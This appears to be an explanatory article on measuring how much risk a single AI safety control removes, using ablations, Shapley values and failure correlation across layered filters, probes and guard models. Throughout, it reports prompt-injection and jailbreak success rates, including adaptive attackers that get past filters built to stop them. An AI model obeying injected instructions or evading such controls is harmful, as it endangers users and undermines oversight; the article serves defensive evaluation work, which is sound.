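# Measuring how much risk a specific safety control actually removes

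## What it means for one safety control to remove risk

Companies that deploy AI systems usually protect them with several measures at once. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers increasingly combine models trained for safety with input filters, output filters and other monitors, and attackers still get through at a high rate. Each identifiable measure is a safety control, or control, and all the controls that protect one system form its stack. A safety test usually scores the whole stack. It is harder to measure how much a single control contributes to that score, because a system can pass its test while one of its controls does nothing.

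In a hypothetical case, a company runs an email agent, a language model that reads a user's inbox and can send, forward and delete messages. An input filter screens each email before the model sees it. Testers give the agent 1,000 tasks in which an attacker has planted a malicious instruction in the inbox, and count the harmful actions it takes, such as forwarding private messages to a stranger. The agent takes 20, a rate of 2%, and passes because the company's limit is 3%.

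If the same agent would have taken 80 harmful actions without the filter, the filter prevented 60 of them. But if the model ignores most planted instructions, and the filter catches only ones the model would have ignored, the agent would have taken only 20 harmful actions even without the filter, so the filter prevented none. In both cases, the company sees 20 failures and a passing result.

A control's marginal risk reduction is the risk when the control is disabled or replaced minus the risk when it is working, with the rest of the system the same. The company deploys only one of these two versions of the system, so it has to build the other or infer how it would behave. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, in a test of browser use, attacks succeeded in 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 without safeguards. Those safeguards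 always run in the product under test, Claude Cowork, so Anthropic switched them off to get a baseline for comparison.

A control can block many more attacks than the number of failures it prevents. In *ChannelGuard*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) built a filter that checks text as it passes between the parts of a multi-agent system, and attacked the system through the output of its tools. The filter blocked all 30 attacks on each of five models. Without the filter, none of the 30 attacks succeeded on four of those models, and only two succeeded on the fifth, so the 150 blocks prevented two failures.

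### Three ways to express the difference

Write p_off for the failure rate in the off condition and p_on for the rate in the on condition. In the first version of the email example, p_off is 0.08 and p_on is 0.02. Evaluators can report the difference in three ways, all of them familiar from drug trials:

- absolute reduction: p_off − p_on = 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points;
- relative reduction: (p_off − p_on) / p_off = 0.06 / 0.08 = 75%;
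- risk ratio: p_on / p_off = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25, which is always one minus the relative reduction.

The absolute reduction is the marginal risk reduction itself, and it is the only one of the three that converts into a count. A reduction of 0.06 means the control prevents one harmful action for about every 17 attacked tasks (1 / 0.06). The other two measures describe what share of the failures the control stops or lets through, regardless of how many failures there are. These measures can make the same control look quite different. Anthropic measured how often planted instructions took over its models with and without "probes", detectors that inspect the results a tool returns before the model acts on them. It ran the coding test with two automated attackers, one stronger than the other, and a separate test in which the model operates a computer through the screen.

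| Comparison | Off | On | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email agent, filter matters | 8% | 2% | 6 points | 75% | 0.25 |
| Email agent, filter redundant | 2% | 2% | 0 points | 0% | 1 |
| Fable 5.1, coding, weaker attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 7.21 points | 78% | 0.22 |
| Fable 5.1, coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 44.07 points | 77% | 0.23 |
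| Fable 5.1, computer use | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0 points | 0% | 1 |

Against the stronger attacker, the probes removed six times as many percentage points, but the risk ratio barely changed. Even so, the ratio may not be a stable property of a control. In the same system card, the probes reduced the failure rate of Claude Sonnet 5 (in its thinking mode) under the stronger attacker only from 19.47% to 15.76%, a ratio of 0.81. The ratio of 1 in the computer-use row is weak evidence about the probes because it rests on two successful attempts out of 2,800. Any report should include both failure rates, since a reader can compute all three measures from them but can't recover the rates from a ratio.

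### Kinds of control, and what they face

Refusal training changes the model's weights so that it declines harmful requests. Input and output classifiers are separate programs, often smaller models, that read what goes into or comes out of the model and block what looks dangerous. A permission check determines whether an agent may take an action, such as whether the email agent may write to an address outside the company. Human approval leaves that decision to a person. An account ban shuts out a user whom the operator has caught misusing the system.

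These act at different moments, which affects what a test can detect. A ban prevents later tasks but not the one that triggered it, so a test made of 1,000 separate tasks will show no reduction from it, however useful it is. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* similarly distinguishes system safeguards, which stop people who have access from getting harmful behavior out of the system, from access safeguards, which keep people off it. It adds maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two effective over time.

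Two kinds of attack come up throughout the research. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and words a request so that the model or its classifiers let through something they should stop. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. The attacker hides an instruction in material that an agent will read during a task, such as a web page, a file or, in the invented example, an email. Anthropic points out that the attacker need not pick a target, because one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarizes it. A control that is good against one kind of attack may be nearly useless against the other. For example, training a model to refuse harmful requests may not help much against an injected instruction to forward messages, because that is an ordinary thing to ask of an email agent and looks harmless even when it comes from an attacker.

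### What has to be stated before the number means anything

The claim "the filter removes 6 percentage points of risk" is incomplete unless the evaluator also says which failure was counted, on which tasks or traffic, which attacker the filter faced and with what budget, which other controls were running, and what replaced the filter in the comparison.

How much risk a control appears to remove can also depend on whether failures are counted by attempt or by scenario. In Anthropic's coding test, the stronger attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The probes cut the share of successful attempts from 56.87% to 12.80%, but they cut the number of scenarios with at least one success only from 38 to 36. The per-attempt figures are more relevant to a company worried about an attacker who can try only once, and the per-scenario figures to a company worried about one who can keep trying.

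Each run also needs a grader, which can be a person, a program or another model, to decide whether it failed. A program is enough when the failure is concrete. Hossain and colleagues planted instructions to print a harmless marker word and checked whether the word appeared in the final answer. Harmful text is much harder to grade, and researchers commonly use a language model for it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe three problems with this: many such graders count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, attackers can fool them, and an output filter that resembles the grader can score almost perfectly without being effective on the cases that the grader misses. The last problem is the worst for measuring a single control, because it improves the results only for runs with the control on. Graders can also decline to answer, and an evaluator who counts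 those runs as safe will miss any successful attacks among them. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, separate a grader's abstentions from its judgments.

Errors that affect both conditions equally distort the comparison less, but they can still change the result. If the email agent's grader misses half of all harmful actions, it counts 40 and 10 instead of 80 and 20. The ratio is still 0.25, but the absolute reduction falls from 60 to 30. If the grader instead wrongly flags the same ten harmless runs in each condition, it counts 90 and 30, which leaves the absolute reduction at 60 but raises the ratio to 0.33.

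The choice of tasks sets the scale. The example's 6 points apply to tasks that contain an attack. If only one task in 1,000 does, and the agent never takes these actions unprompted, the reduction over all traffic is 0.006 percentage points. Both numbers are correct, and a reader who mistakes one for the other is wrong by a factor of a thousand. (How to get from either to an amount of harm is a further step.)

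How much risk a control removes also depends on the attacker. Hossain and colleagues' filter cut the success rate of direct prompt injection from 80% to 3% on one open model, Qwen3-4B, and from 77% to 10% on another, Llama-3.1-8B. Against an attacker who knew the filter's contents, it cut the rate only from 63% to 60% on Qwen and left it at 57% on Llama. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around a small open model, one at a time, with an automated attacker that adjusted to each. A guard model, a classifier that checks prompts and responses, cut attack success from 74% to 3%. One other safeguard cut it to 65%, and results for the remaining five were within the margin of error of having no safeguard. A second type of attacker, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the guard model 19% of the time. As Rando and colleagues argue, there is no natural limit on what an attacker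 may try in a jailbreak, so the evaluator has to choose a limit and state it.

The rest of the stack matters just as much, since one control may stop attacks that another would have stopped anyway. In Hossain and colleagues' tests of GPT-5 on Microsoft's Azure cloud, none of the 90 tool and memory attacks in a pooled set succeeded even without the researchers' filter. Azure's own filter stopped 54 of them, and the model dealt with the other 36. Their filter may remove some risk if the same application runs on a host that has no filter like Azure's. Anthropic's 44-point figure for Fable 5.1 also depends on another safeguard, which handed many of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so the test measured how well the probes protect Opus 4.8.

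The same control can reduce risk with one model and increase it with another. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that attacks AI agents operating a control room, switched a set of guardrails on and off with everything else fixed. The guardrails lowered attack success by as much as 16.7 points when GPT-5.4-mini ran the agents, but whether they helped or hurt depended on the model. One plausible reason is that the guardrails react to structured output, such as a formal request for an action, while Claude Haiku 4.5 more often produced its harmful turns as unstructured prose. Such differences support the recommendation in GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that developers report on each major deployment configuration rather than once per model.

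Last, "off" needs a definition. The company with the email agent might replace its filter with nothing, with a cheap keyword list, or with the filter it used last year. Anthropic published figures for all but the keyword list in an earlier test of browser agents. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no added safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The improved set removes 6.6 points compared with nothing and 6.2 compared with what came before it. The old set removed 0.4, which is close to the redundant filter of the invented example. (Switching a control off is also a technical matter, and different ways of doing it can give different results.)

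### False blocks

A filter that stops every email would reduce the agent's harmful actions from 80 to zero. Its absolute reduction would be 8 points, its relative reduction 100% and its risk ratio 0, but nobody could use the agent. Rando and colleagues similarly point out that a model that refuses every request is trivially safe. None of the three measures reflects this loss of usefulness, so the reduction needs to be read alongside the rate of false blocks, which are harmless requests or actions that the control stops. GovAI and Hossain and colleagues both recommend reporting the two together.

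When attacks are rare, a filter that stops a small share of harmless tasks can still stop many of them for each harmful action it prevents. Suppose the email filter stops 10 in every 1,000 harmless tasks, and one task in 1,000 carries an attack. Over a million tasks, it prevents 60 harmful actions and stops 9,990 harmless tasks, or about 167 for each harmful action prevented. That may be worthwhile if the harm is a leaked client file and a stopped task needs only a second click, but it is not if the stopped tasks are urgent. The filter's effect on harmless tasks, like its effect on harm, is the difference between results with and without it. The model alone would have refused some of those harmless tasks, so they should not count against the filter.

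Developers can usually remove more risk by accepting more false blocks. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin". Its cybersecurity classifiers block requests that are probably fine, and the company set the margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. At that model's launch, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes justified triggers, so the share of sessions with a false block can be no higher. Because it averages over all users, it also doesn't show that people who do security work will run into false blocks far more often than people who don't.

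An evaluator can compare controls fairly by holding the false-block rate fixed. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each adjustable safeguard to block 1% of 805 ordinary instructions before measuring what it stopped. The 1% rate did not hold on other collections of harmless prompts, and all seven safeguards together had a false-refusal rate of 83%. A control's false-block rate, like its risk reduction, depends on the traffic used to measure it.

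## Theory: how layered controls share the credit

A control removes less risk when another control would have stopped the same attacks, so its marginal risk reduction depends on what else is running. Suppose a company has two filters, A and B, and runs the same attacks against its model in all four combinations:

| Filters running | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| A only | 10% |
| B only | 12% |
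| A and B | 8% |

If the company adds A first, attack success falls by 30 points, from 40% to 10%. If it already has B, adding A lowers the rate by only 4 points, from 12% to 8%. B removes 28 points if added first and 2 if added last. These are the filters' first-in and last-in contributions. Together the filters remove 32 points, but their first-in contributions total 58 and their last-in contributions total 6.

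### Buying, retiring and dividing credit

A company with no filters that can afford only one should compare first-in contributions, and would pick A. A company that wants to retire a filter should compare last-in contributions. Dropping A from the full stack raises attack success by 4 points, and dropping B raises it by 2. The last-in figure also applies to buying a second filter, so adding B lowers attack success by only 2 points for a company that already has A, though it would lower it by 28 for a company with no filters. An evaluator who switches off one control in a deployed stack and leaves the rest running measures that control's last-in contribution.

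Sometimes a company wants to divide the credit for all 32 points, for example to split a budget between the teams that maintain the filters. The usual tool is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953. It is a control's average contribution over every order in which the company could have added the controls. Two filters have two possible orders, so A gets (30 + 4) / 2 = 17 points and B gets (28 + 2) / 2 = 15, which add up to 32. For n controls, the formula is:

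Shapley value of control i = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [R(S) − R(S and i)]

The sum runs over every group S of the other controls, s is the number of controls in S, and R is the attack success rate with only the listed controls running. The fraction is the proportion of the n! possible orders in which exactly the controls in S come before i. *Compositional RL* (2026), which uses the value to credit language models that work in teams, lists the four conditions that together determine it uniquely: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member that never changes the result gets nothing, and when two problems are combined, each member's share is the sum of its shares in the two. An exact calculation requires testing every combination of controls, so two controls need four tests and seven need 128.

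The Shapley value is a poor guide to whether to buy or retire a control, because no decision about A alone changes the company's risk by 17 points. It is also a poor way to pick a set of controls, since the two with the highest values may overlap. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) ranks attacks by their Shapley value as training material for safer models, and it treats choosing a subset under a budget as a separate problem.

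The gap between first-in and later contributions can be large in real systems. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested combinations of three defenses for a question-answering system whose document store an attacker had tampered with. The defense that removes poisoned passages during retrieval contributed 0.435 alone, but only 0.148 when a second defense checked the material at the answer-writing stage, partly because the second defense would have rejected the same passages. An evaluation that varied one defense at a time would have produced only one of these numbers, and readers could not have told whether it measured the retrieval defense's contribution alone or alongside the second defense.

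The model's own refusals are part of the stack too. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) counted a guardrail's refusals separately from those of the model behind it. When the guardrail read what the attacker actually sent, it made 41–45% of the refusals and the model made the rest. That share may overstate the guardrail's last-in contribution, because a guardrail that acts first gets credit for requests the model would have refused anyway. A contribution can also be negative. In *NRT-Bench*, the same guardrails helped GPT-5.4-mini but, in one setting, raised attack success by 9.8 points when Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the agents.

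### Why failure rates rarely multiply

People often justify a stack of controls by multiplying their failure rates. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives a simple example. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently, and harm requires all ten to fail, harm occurs once in ten billion cases. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) use made-up rates for three layers. A model refuses 60% of direct prompt injections, an input classifier catches 70% and an output filter catches 50%, so 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6% get through. They warn that the rule doesn't hold when the layers come from the same model family, or when none of them can read the language of the attack.

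For two controls that see the same attacks, an exact formula replaces the multiplication. Let p1 and p2 be the shares of attacks that get past each control, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the two outcomes across attacks. Then:

joint breach = p1 p2 + ρ √[p1 (1 − p1) p2 (1 − p2)]

This follows from the definition of correlation for outcomes that are either yes or no. It assumes that both controls judge the same input and that an attack succeeds only if it gets past both. (It needs more care in a cascade, where one stage decides which inputs reach the next, a problem that *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) examines.)

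In the invented table, p1 is 0.10 and p2 is 0.12. Multiplying them gives a predicted joint breach rate of 1.2%, but the company observed 8%. The square root is 0.0975, so ρ = (0.08 − 0.012) / 0.0975, or about 0.70. ρ can't reach 1 here because the two rates differ. If every attack that gets past A also got past B, the joint breach rate would be 10% and ρ would be 0.90, so 0.70 is close to the maximum.

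Some of the correlation between the filters would appear even if they shared no blind spot. The model resists 60% of the attacks by itself, and those attacks fail whichever filter is running, so the results for A and B agree on all of them. Of the remaining 40%, A lets through a quarter (10 out of 40) and B lets through 30% (12 out of 40). If the filters work independently on these attacks, 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% of them get past both, which is 3% of all attacks. The difference in difficulty between the two groups of attacks would then produce a correlation of ρ = (0.03 − 0.012) / 0.0975, or about 0.18. The other 5 percentage points of joint breach need another explanation, such as a shared weakness or further differences in difficulty among the 40%.

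| How the filters overlap | Joint breach | ρ | A's last-in contribution | A's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rates multiply | 1.2% | 0 | 10.8 points | 20.4 points |
| Independent on attacks the model doesn't resist | 3% | 0.18 | 9 points | 19.5 points |
| The company's result | 8% | 0.70 | 4 points | 17 points |
| B stops nothing that A misses | 10% | 0.90 | 2 points | 16 points |

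A's first-in contribution is 30 points in every row, so testing each filter alone can't distinguish these cases. It helps to look at the risk ratio, which is the share of attacks reaching A that it lets through. In the second row, the ratio is 0.25 whether A comes first (10 out of 40) or last (3 out of 12), although A's absolute reduction falls from 30 points to 9. In the company's actual result, the ratio rises from 0.25 when A comes first to 0.67 when it comes last (8 out of 12). A late control usually removes fewer points than an early one, even without special overlap, but a higher ratio in the late position means the attacks B misses are also unusually hard for A.

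*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) gives a more general version for systems that detect intruders. Each detector has some probability of missing each possible attack. Even if two detectors miss any given attack independently, the chance that both miss the next one is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of those probabilities across attacks. The covariance is positive when both detectors find the same attacks hard. In the second row of the table it is 0.018, the gap between 1.2% and 3%. It can be negative when the detectors have complementary weaknesses, so the two best detectors don't necessarily make the best pair. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors by type of attack, because an average over all attacks doesn't show where each one is weak.

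Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found such a case among controls that check an AI agent's actions before they run. One control was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. Of 560 actions that should have been blocked, one judge missed 59. A second judge also missed 59 on its own, but caught 30 of the first judge's misses. The rules missed more actions overall (13.4%, against 10.5% for each judge) but caught 52 of the first judge's 59 misses. They were the better addition to the first judge because they mostly missed different actions.

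Yang converts these results into a number of equivalent independent layers, ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g), where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. When the joint miss rate is the product of the separate miss rates, this number equals the actual number of layers. Pairs of judges were worth 1.2 to 1.6 layers, while the rules plus one judge were worth 1.8 to 2.1. Filters A and B in the invented example score 1.14. Neither using judges from different vendors nor making the rules more accurate brought much improvement. Extra rules for cloud systems lowered the rule set's own miss rate, but a stack of three judges already stopped everything the extra rules newly caught.

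Yang's tests didn't include an attacker who adapted to the controls. The advantage of mixing rules and judges also shrank on another team's collection of risky code, where every control missed most cases and the mixed pairs were only about midway between complete overlap and independence. Yang couldn't establish how much of the judges' overlap came from the difficulty of the cases, because estimates ranged from 32% to 62% depending on how he scored difficulty and what he counted as a miss.

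### Lessons from reliability engineering

Engineers faced the same problem in nuclear plants and aircraft long before developers layered filters around language models. In a common-cause failure, a single event or flaw defeats several protections, as when a flood disables both a pump and its backup. Engineers often quantify this with the beta factor, the probability that the cause of one protection's failure also disables the others.

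Software can have common-cause failures without any shared hardware. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. People with similar training made similar mistakes in the same hard places. The paper also describes a recent test of programs written by twelve AI models for 224 problems. Taking the majority answer from five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

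*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) concludes from this history that nobody can assume versions of a program fail independently, and that measuring the actual dependence is hard. But the dependence isn't always strong. In *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen (2004) studied more than 6,000 programs written for one fairly simple task. Difficulty varied little across inputs, and the gain from combining programs was close to what it would be if they failed independently.

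An attacker can make common-cause failures more likely by looking for shared weaknesses. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of several servers that do the same job. Each extra server adds work for an attacker who must guess a separate password for each one, but almost none for an attacker who can use a back door that all the servers share. The failures of the same stack of controls can therefore range from independent to nearly identical, depending on the attacker.

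Reliability engineers also have several "importance measures" for a single component. *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip, 1981) explains that redundancy makes these measures necessary, because the effect of one failure depends on which other components have already failed. PTC's *Birnbaum Importance* defines Birnbaum importance as the probability that the system fails if the component has failed, minus the probability that the system fails if the component has not.

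Filter A counts as "failed" when it is out of service. If B never goes down, A's Birnbaum importance is its last-in contribution of 4 points. If B is down 10% of the time, independently of A, A's importance rises to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 30 = 6.6 points, because A is sometimes the only filter working. If B is down half the time, it is 17 points, the same as A's Shapley value. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip show a related link for larger systems. When components fail in random order without repair, a component's Shapley value is the probability that its failure is the one that brings the system down.

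These calculations change if both filters run on one server that sometimes crashes. A is then down whenever B is, so A never serves as a backup, and the extra 2.6 points disappear. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip warn that common causes of failure like this violate the independence assumption behind much of the work on importance measures.

Risk achievement worth is the risk with a component out of service divided by the present risk. It is 12 / 8 = 1.5 for A and 10 / 8 = 1.25 for B. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, recommend it for deciding which components most need maintenance. They propose a second measure, risk reduction worth, for deciding what to improve. It compares present risk with the risk if the component never failed. It can't rank filters in a stack where one block is enough to stop an attack, because making either A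 or B perfect would bring attack success to zero.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the US nuclear regulator, warned in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) that components may be insignificant individually but significant as a group. Some nuclear applications use a cutoff of 2 for risk achievement worth, alongside another measure, and neither A nor B would count as important under that cutoff. If a company removed both for that reason, attack success would rise from 8% to 40%.

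### Seven controls, tested alone and together

Alotaibi and Ahmed made the most direct attempt to measure overlap between controls around a language model. They argue that "do these controls fail together?" could refer to three different quantities:

- **Co-vulnerability by behavior:** whether the same harmful requests get through when an attacker targets each control separately, with prompts tuned to that control.
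- **Co-failure on one prompt:** whether two controls let through the same prompt, which is what the correlation formula describes.
- **Residual of the assembled stack:** how often an attacker succeeds against all the controls at once, which is what a company actually faces.

The first can be high while the second is low if an attacker can beat each control but needs a different prompt for each. Neither determines the third, because a control that rewrites a prompt or changes the model's instructions also changes what later controls receive.

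The seven controls were two filters that look for unusual text, two probes that read the model's internal activity, a guard model, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and an aggregator that runs altered copies of each prompt and takes a vote. Alotaibi and Ahmed applied them to two open models, Vicuna-7B-v1.5 and the more cautious Llama-2-7b-chat. An automated attacker with information about the control it faced tried to elicit 100 harmful behaviors, in three separate runs per control.

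For the first quantity, they needed to know how much correlation the attack produces by itself, so they ran it repeatedly against Vicuna with no controls and compared which behaviors succeeded. The average correlation between runs was 0.620. This served as the null, the level a pair of controls had to exceed before its overlap meant anything. Correlations among the 15 pairs that excluded the guard model ran from 0.488 to 0.646, which would look like strong evidence of shared weaknesses without the null. Only five pairs exceeded it, by at most 0.026, while the three comparisons behind the null differed from one another by up to 0.094. None of the 15 pairs could therefore be distinguished from two runs of the same attack against an undefended model.

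A correlation near 0.62 means the controls are still not independent, but most of it reflects difficulty, as in the invented example. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how easily each behavior could be elicited from the bare model, the average correlation among these pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. Pairs that included the guard model had correlations of only 0.014 to 0.110 because the guard blocked nearly everything, which left almost no variation to correlate. These low correlations are therefore not evidence that the guard complements the other controls unusually well.

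A high correlation between two controls can also be misread, because it may mean only that both stop few attacks that would otherwise succeed. Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts from all the attacks on Vicuna and gave each one to every control. The results of one text filter and one probe had a correlation of 1.000 because neither blocked any prompts. Two more controls blocked only 7 and 30 of the 800. On Llama-2, one probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, yet its results still had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the undefended model, because almost all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The researchers could identify these cases only because they also scored the model with no controls.

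For the third quantity, they attacked assembled stacks on Vicuna. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time against all seven controls and 3% against the guard model alone, a difference too small to measure. Without the guard model, attacks on the other six succeeded 57% of the time. Counting only the behaviors that had got past each of the six separately would have predicted 47%, so testing controls one at a time made the stack look safer than it was. Four pairs of controls tested together showed the same bias, and no pair did better than its stronger control alone.

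These results are enough to divide the credit between the guard model and the other six controls as a group. Attack success was 74% with no controls, 3% with the guard alone, 57% with the other six and 2% with all seven. The guard removes 71 points when added first and 55 when added last, so its Shapley value is the average, 63. The other six remove 17 points without the guard and about 1 with it, for a Shapley value of 9. The attacker ran a new search against each configuration, so these figures account for how it adapted to each one.

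Combining the controls also created new false blocks. The full stack refused 83 in 100 harmless prompts, including 23 that no control had refused alone. Adding up the false blocks of individual controls would therefore have missed those 23.

The guard model's large contribution depended on the attacker. Against the second attacker, it cut the success rate only from 22% with no controls to 19%. That is about nine fewer successes in 300 attempts, which could easily be chance. Alotaibi and Ahmed say the guard was still useful against this attacker because 81% of attempts failed, but 78% failed with no controls. The system prompt that encourages refusal did better, cutting success from 22% to 7%, although it had done nothing against the first attacker. A company that tested with only one of these attackers could have kept the wrong control.

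Both models date from 2023 and have about 7 billion parameters, and the study covers only single-turn jailbreaks, so its percentages are weak evidence of how much current controls overlap. The main target was deliberately weak, because researchers can't measure whether two controls fail together unless both fail reasonably often. On Llama-2, where the first attacker succeeded only about 15% of the time without controls, the three estimates of the null were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, too scattered for a useful comparison. A well-defended current system could be even harder to study this way, because fewer attacks would get through.

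## Experiments that switch a control off

An ablation is an experiment that disables or alters one component of a system to see what changes. The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze everything that could affect the result: the model, the code, the settings, the order of the inputs, and anything the system remembers from one input to the next.
2. Run the test with the control on, and check that the results match the ones already on record.
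3. Change one component.
4. Run the same inputs again from the same starting state.
5. Compare the two runs input by input, and count the decisions that changed in each direction.

The last step can reveal effects that don't show up in an overall score. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran ablations on BARBICAN, a gateway that their research group built to screen an AI agent's tool calls for prompt injection. One of its components compares each input with stored attack patterns. Removing that component changed 464 decisions. The gateway missed 258 more attacks but wrongly blocked 206 fewer harmless prompts. These changes mostly cancelled out, so the share of correct decisions fell only from 88.3% to 88.0%.

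An ablation can also overstate how much a control protects a system if the control disrupts the test itself. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, ran scripted attacks on small imitation AI services that had different sets of controls. The attacks produced nine findings of leaked sensitive information when the service had no controls and none when it had only usage limits, even though usage limits aren't designed to prevent leaks. The rate limiter had cut off the tester's rapid requests before the step that extracts the information. An attacker who waited between requests might have succeeded.

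### Where the traffic goes

An evaluator has to specify both what replaces a control and where the control's traffic goes. Without its filter, the email system could pass every email to the agent, hold every email until a person looks at it, or send every email to a backup filter.

This choice greatly changes the result in BARBICAN. Fixed rules and a classifier that compares meanings handle the clear cases. When an input's score falls between two thresholds, the gateway sends it to an "arbitrator", a small neural classifier that labels it malicious or benign. The gateway blocks inputs labeled malicious, and also blocks those labeled benign unless further conditions hold. The test set had 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks. The arbitrator received 7,453 of the prompts, and 96.8% of those were attacks.

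Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş performed four operations on the arbitrator:

- Deletion switches it off.
- Substitution leaves it in place but fixes its answer to a constant.
- Repair corrects a fault in it.
- Transplant puts a different classifier in its position.

| Operation | What the gateway does with the arbitrator's inputs | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, traffic allowed | Allows them, subject to a later check | 674 |
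| Deletion, traffic unresolved | Blocks them unless a release rule still applies | 135 |
| Deletion, built-in fallback | Treats them all as malicious | 12 |
| Substitution, always "malicious" | Blocks them all | 12 |
| Substitution, always "benign" | Releases those that its rules permit | 140 |
| Repair | Follows the corrected classifier's labels, under the same rules | 55 |
| Transplant | Follows a stronger classifier's labels, under the same rules | 16 |

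The three deletion figures differ by a factor of 56 for the same component on the same prompts. The largest comes from letting through the inputs that would have gone to the arbitrator. A later check blocked 6,767 of these 7,453 inputs, and the other 686 got past. The gateway had also released 12 of those 686 when the arbitrator was running, so 674 decisions changed, all but one for the worse. Most of this difference comes from the rule that blocks unresolved inputs, which stops applying once the gateway counts them as allowed. A conventional ablation table would attribute the whole difference to the arbitrator.

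Replacing the arbitrator's answer with a fixed one avoids the problem because the traffic still follows its usual path. When the answer was always "malicious", the gateway blocked the 12 inputs that the working arbitrator had released. All 12 were attacks, so every change was an improvement. When the answer was always "benign", the gateway released another 140 inputs, also all attacks. The arbitrator's answers can therefore affect at most 152 of the 25,000 decisions.

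Each deletion figure is correct, but for a different question a company might have. A company that wants to know what happens if the arbitrator crashes needs the figure for its actual fallback path. If it wants to retire the arbitrator to save computing costs, it can choose where the traffic goes, and the best choice on this test set is to block all of it. That would stop 12 more attacks without adding any false blocks, because the gateway already blocks every harmless input that reaches the arbitrator.

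### Why a better classifier barely helped

The limit of 152 follows from the gateway's release rules. Let B be the set of inputs that reach the arbitrator, and let A be the part of B that the gateway would release after a "benign" answer. If an input is in B but not in A, the gateway blocks it whatever the arbitrator's answer. Two versions of the arbitrator, however different, can therefore lead to different decisions only on inputs in A:

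decisions changed ≤ number of inputs in A

A second limit applies to improvements. A constant answer of "malicious" blocks all of B. A classifier can do better than that only by releasing harmless inputs, and it can release only those in A:

correct decisions gained over "always malicious" ≤ number of harmless inputs in A

Both limits assume that the release rules use only the label, that decisions outside B don't depend on the arbitrator, and that the system doesn't carry information from one input to the next. An evaluator can find A by running the system twice, once normally and once with the answer fixed to "benign".

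In BARBICAN, none of the 152 inputs in A is harmless, so even a perfect classifier could not have beaten one that always answered "malicious". B had about 237 harmless inputs, but the release rules would not have let any of them out.

The gateway's arbitrator, a classifier, had been running with a wrong setting that garbled the text it received. It was worse than chance at telling attacks from harmless prompts, with an AUC (the probability that a classifier scores a random attack above a random harmless prompt) of 0.39. Correcting the setting raised the AUC to 0.86, but the share of attacks the gateway caught fell slightly, from 80.67% to 80.34%. The repaired arbitrator labeled about twice as many inputs benign. Because nearly everything that reached it was an attack, 93% of those labels were wrong, and the gateway released 53 attacks instead of 12.

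For the transplant, the researchers used Prompt Guard 2, a public classifier that is much better at this task. It correctly labeled 202 harmless inputs as benign, but the gateway released none of them. The same classifier changed 1,015 decisions in the earlier position, where scores determine which inputs go to the arbitrator. There it raised the share of attacks caught to 81.31% and lowered the false-block rate from 4.16% to 3.69%. Before buying a better classifier, a company should check whether the classifier's output can change decisions in the position it will occupy.

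A stage's influence can also disappear when developers change something else. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reran earlier versions of BARBICAN's code with the same arbitrator model. In one version, the gateway could have released 3,309 harmless inputs based on the arbitrator's answer. That number fell to zero after the developers removed test prompts from the store of attack patterns. The cleanup was worthwhile because it cut the false-block rate from 65% to 4%, but no test of the arbitrator alone would have revealed that the cleanup also removed the arbitrator's influence.

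A routed classifier can improve decisions much more in other systems. The researchers simulated a two-stage system using public classifiers. Attacks made up 48% of the traffic that reached the second stage. The release rules could release 1,231 harmless inputs, and the second classifier made 972 more correct decisions than "always malicious" and 519 more than "always benign". Deletion and substitution gave similar figures. When the researchers changed the thresholds so that at least 97% of the second stage's traffic was attacks, no classifier could have gained more than 80 correct decisions in 3,000.

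### How researchers usually report ablations

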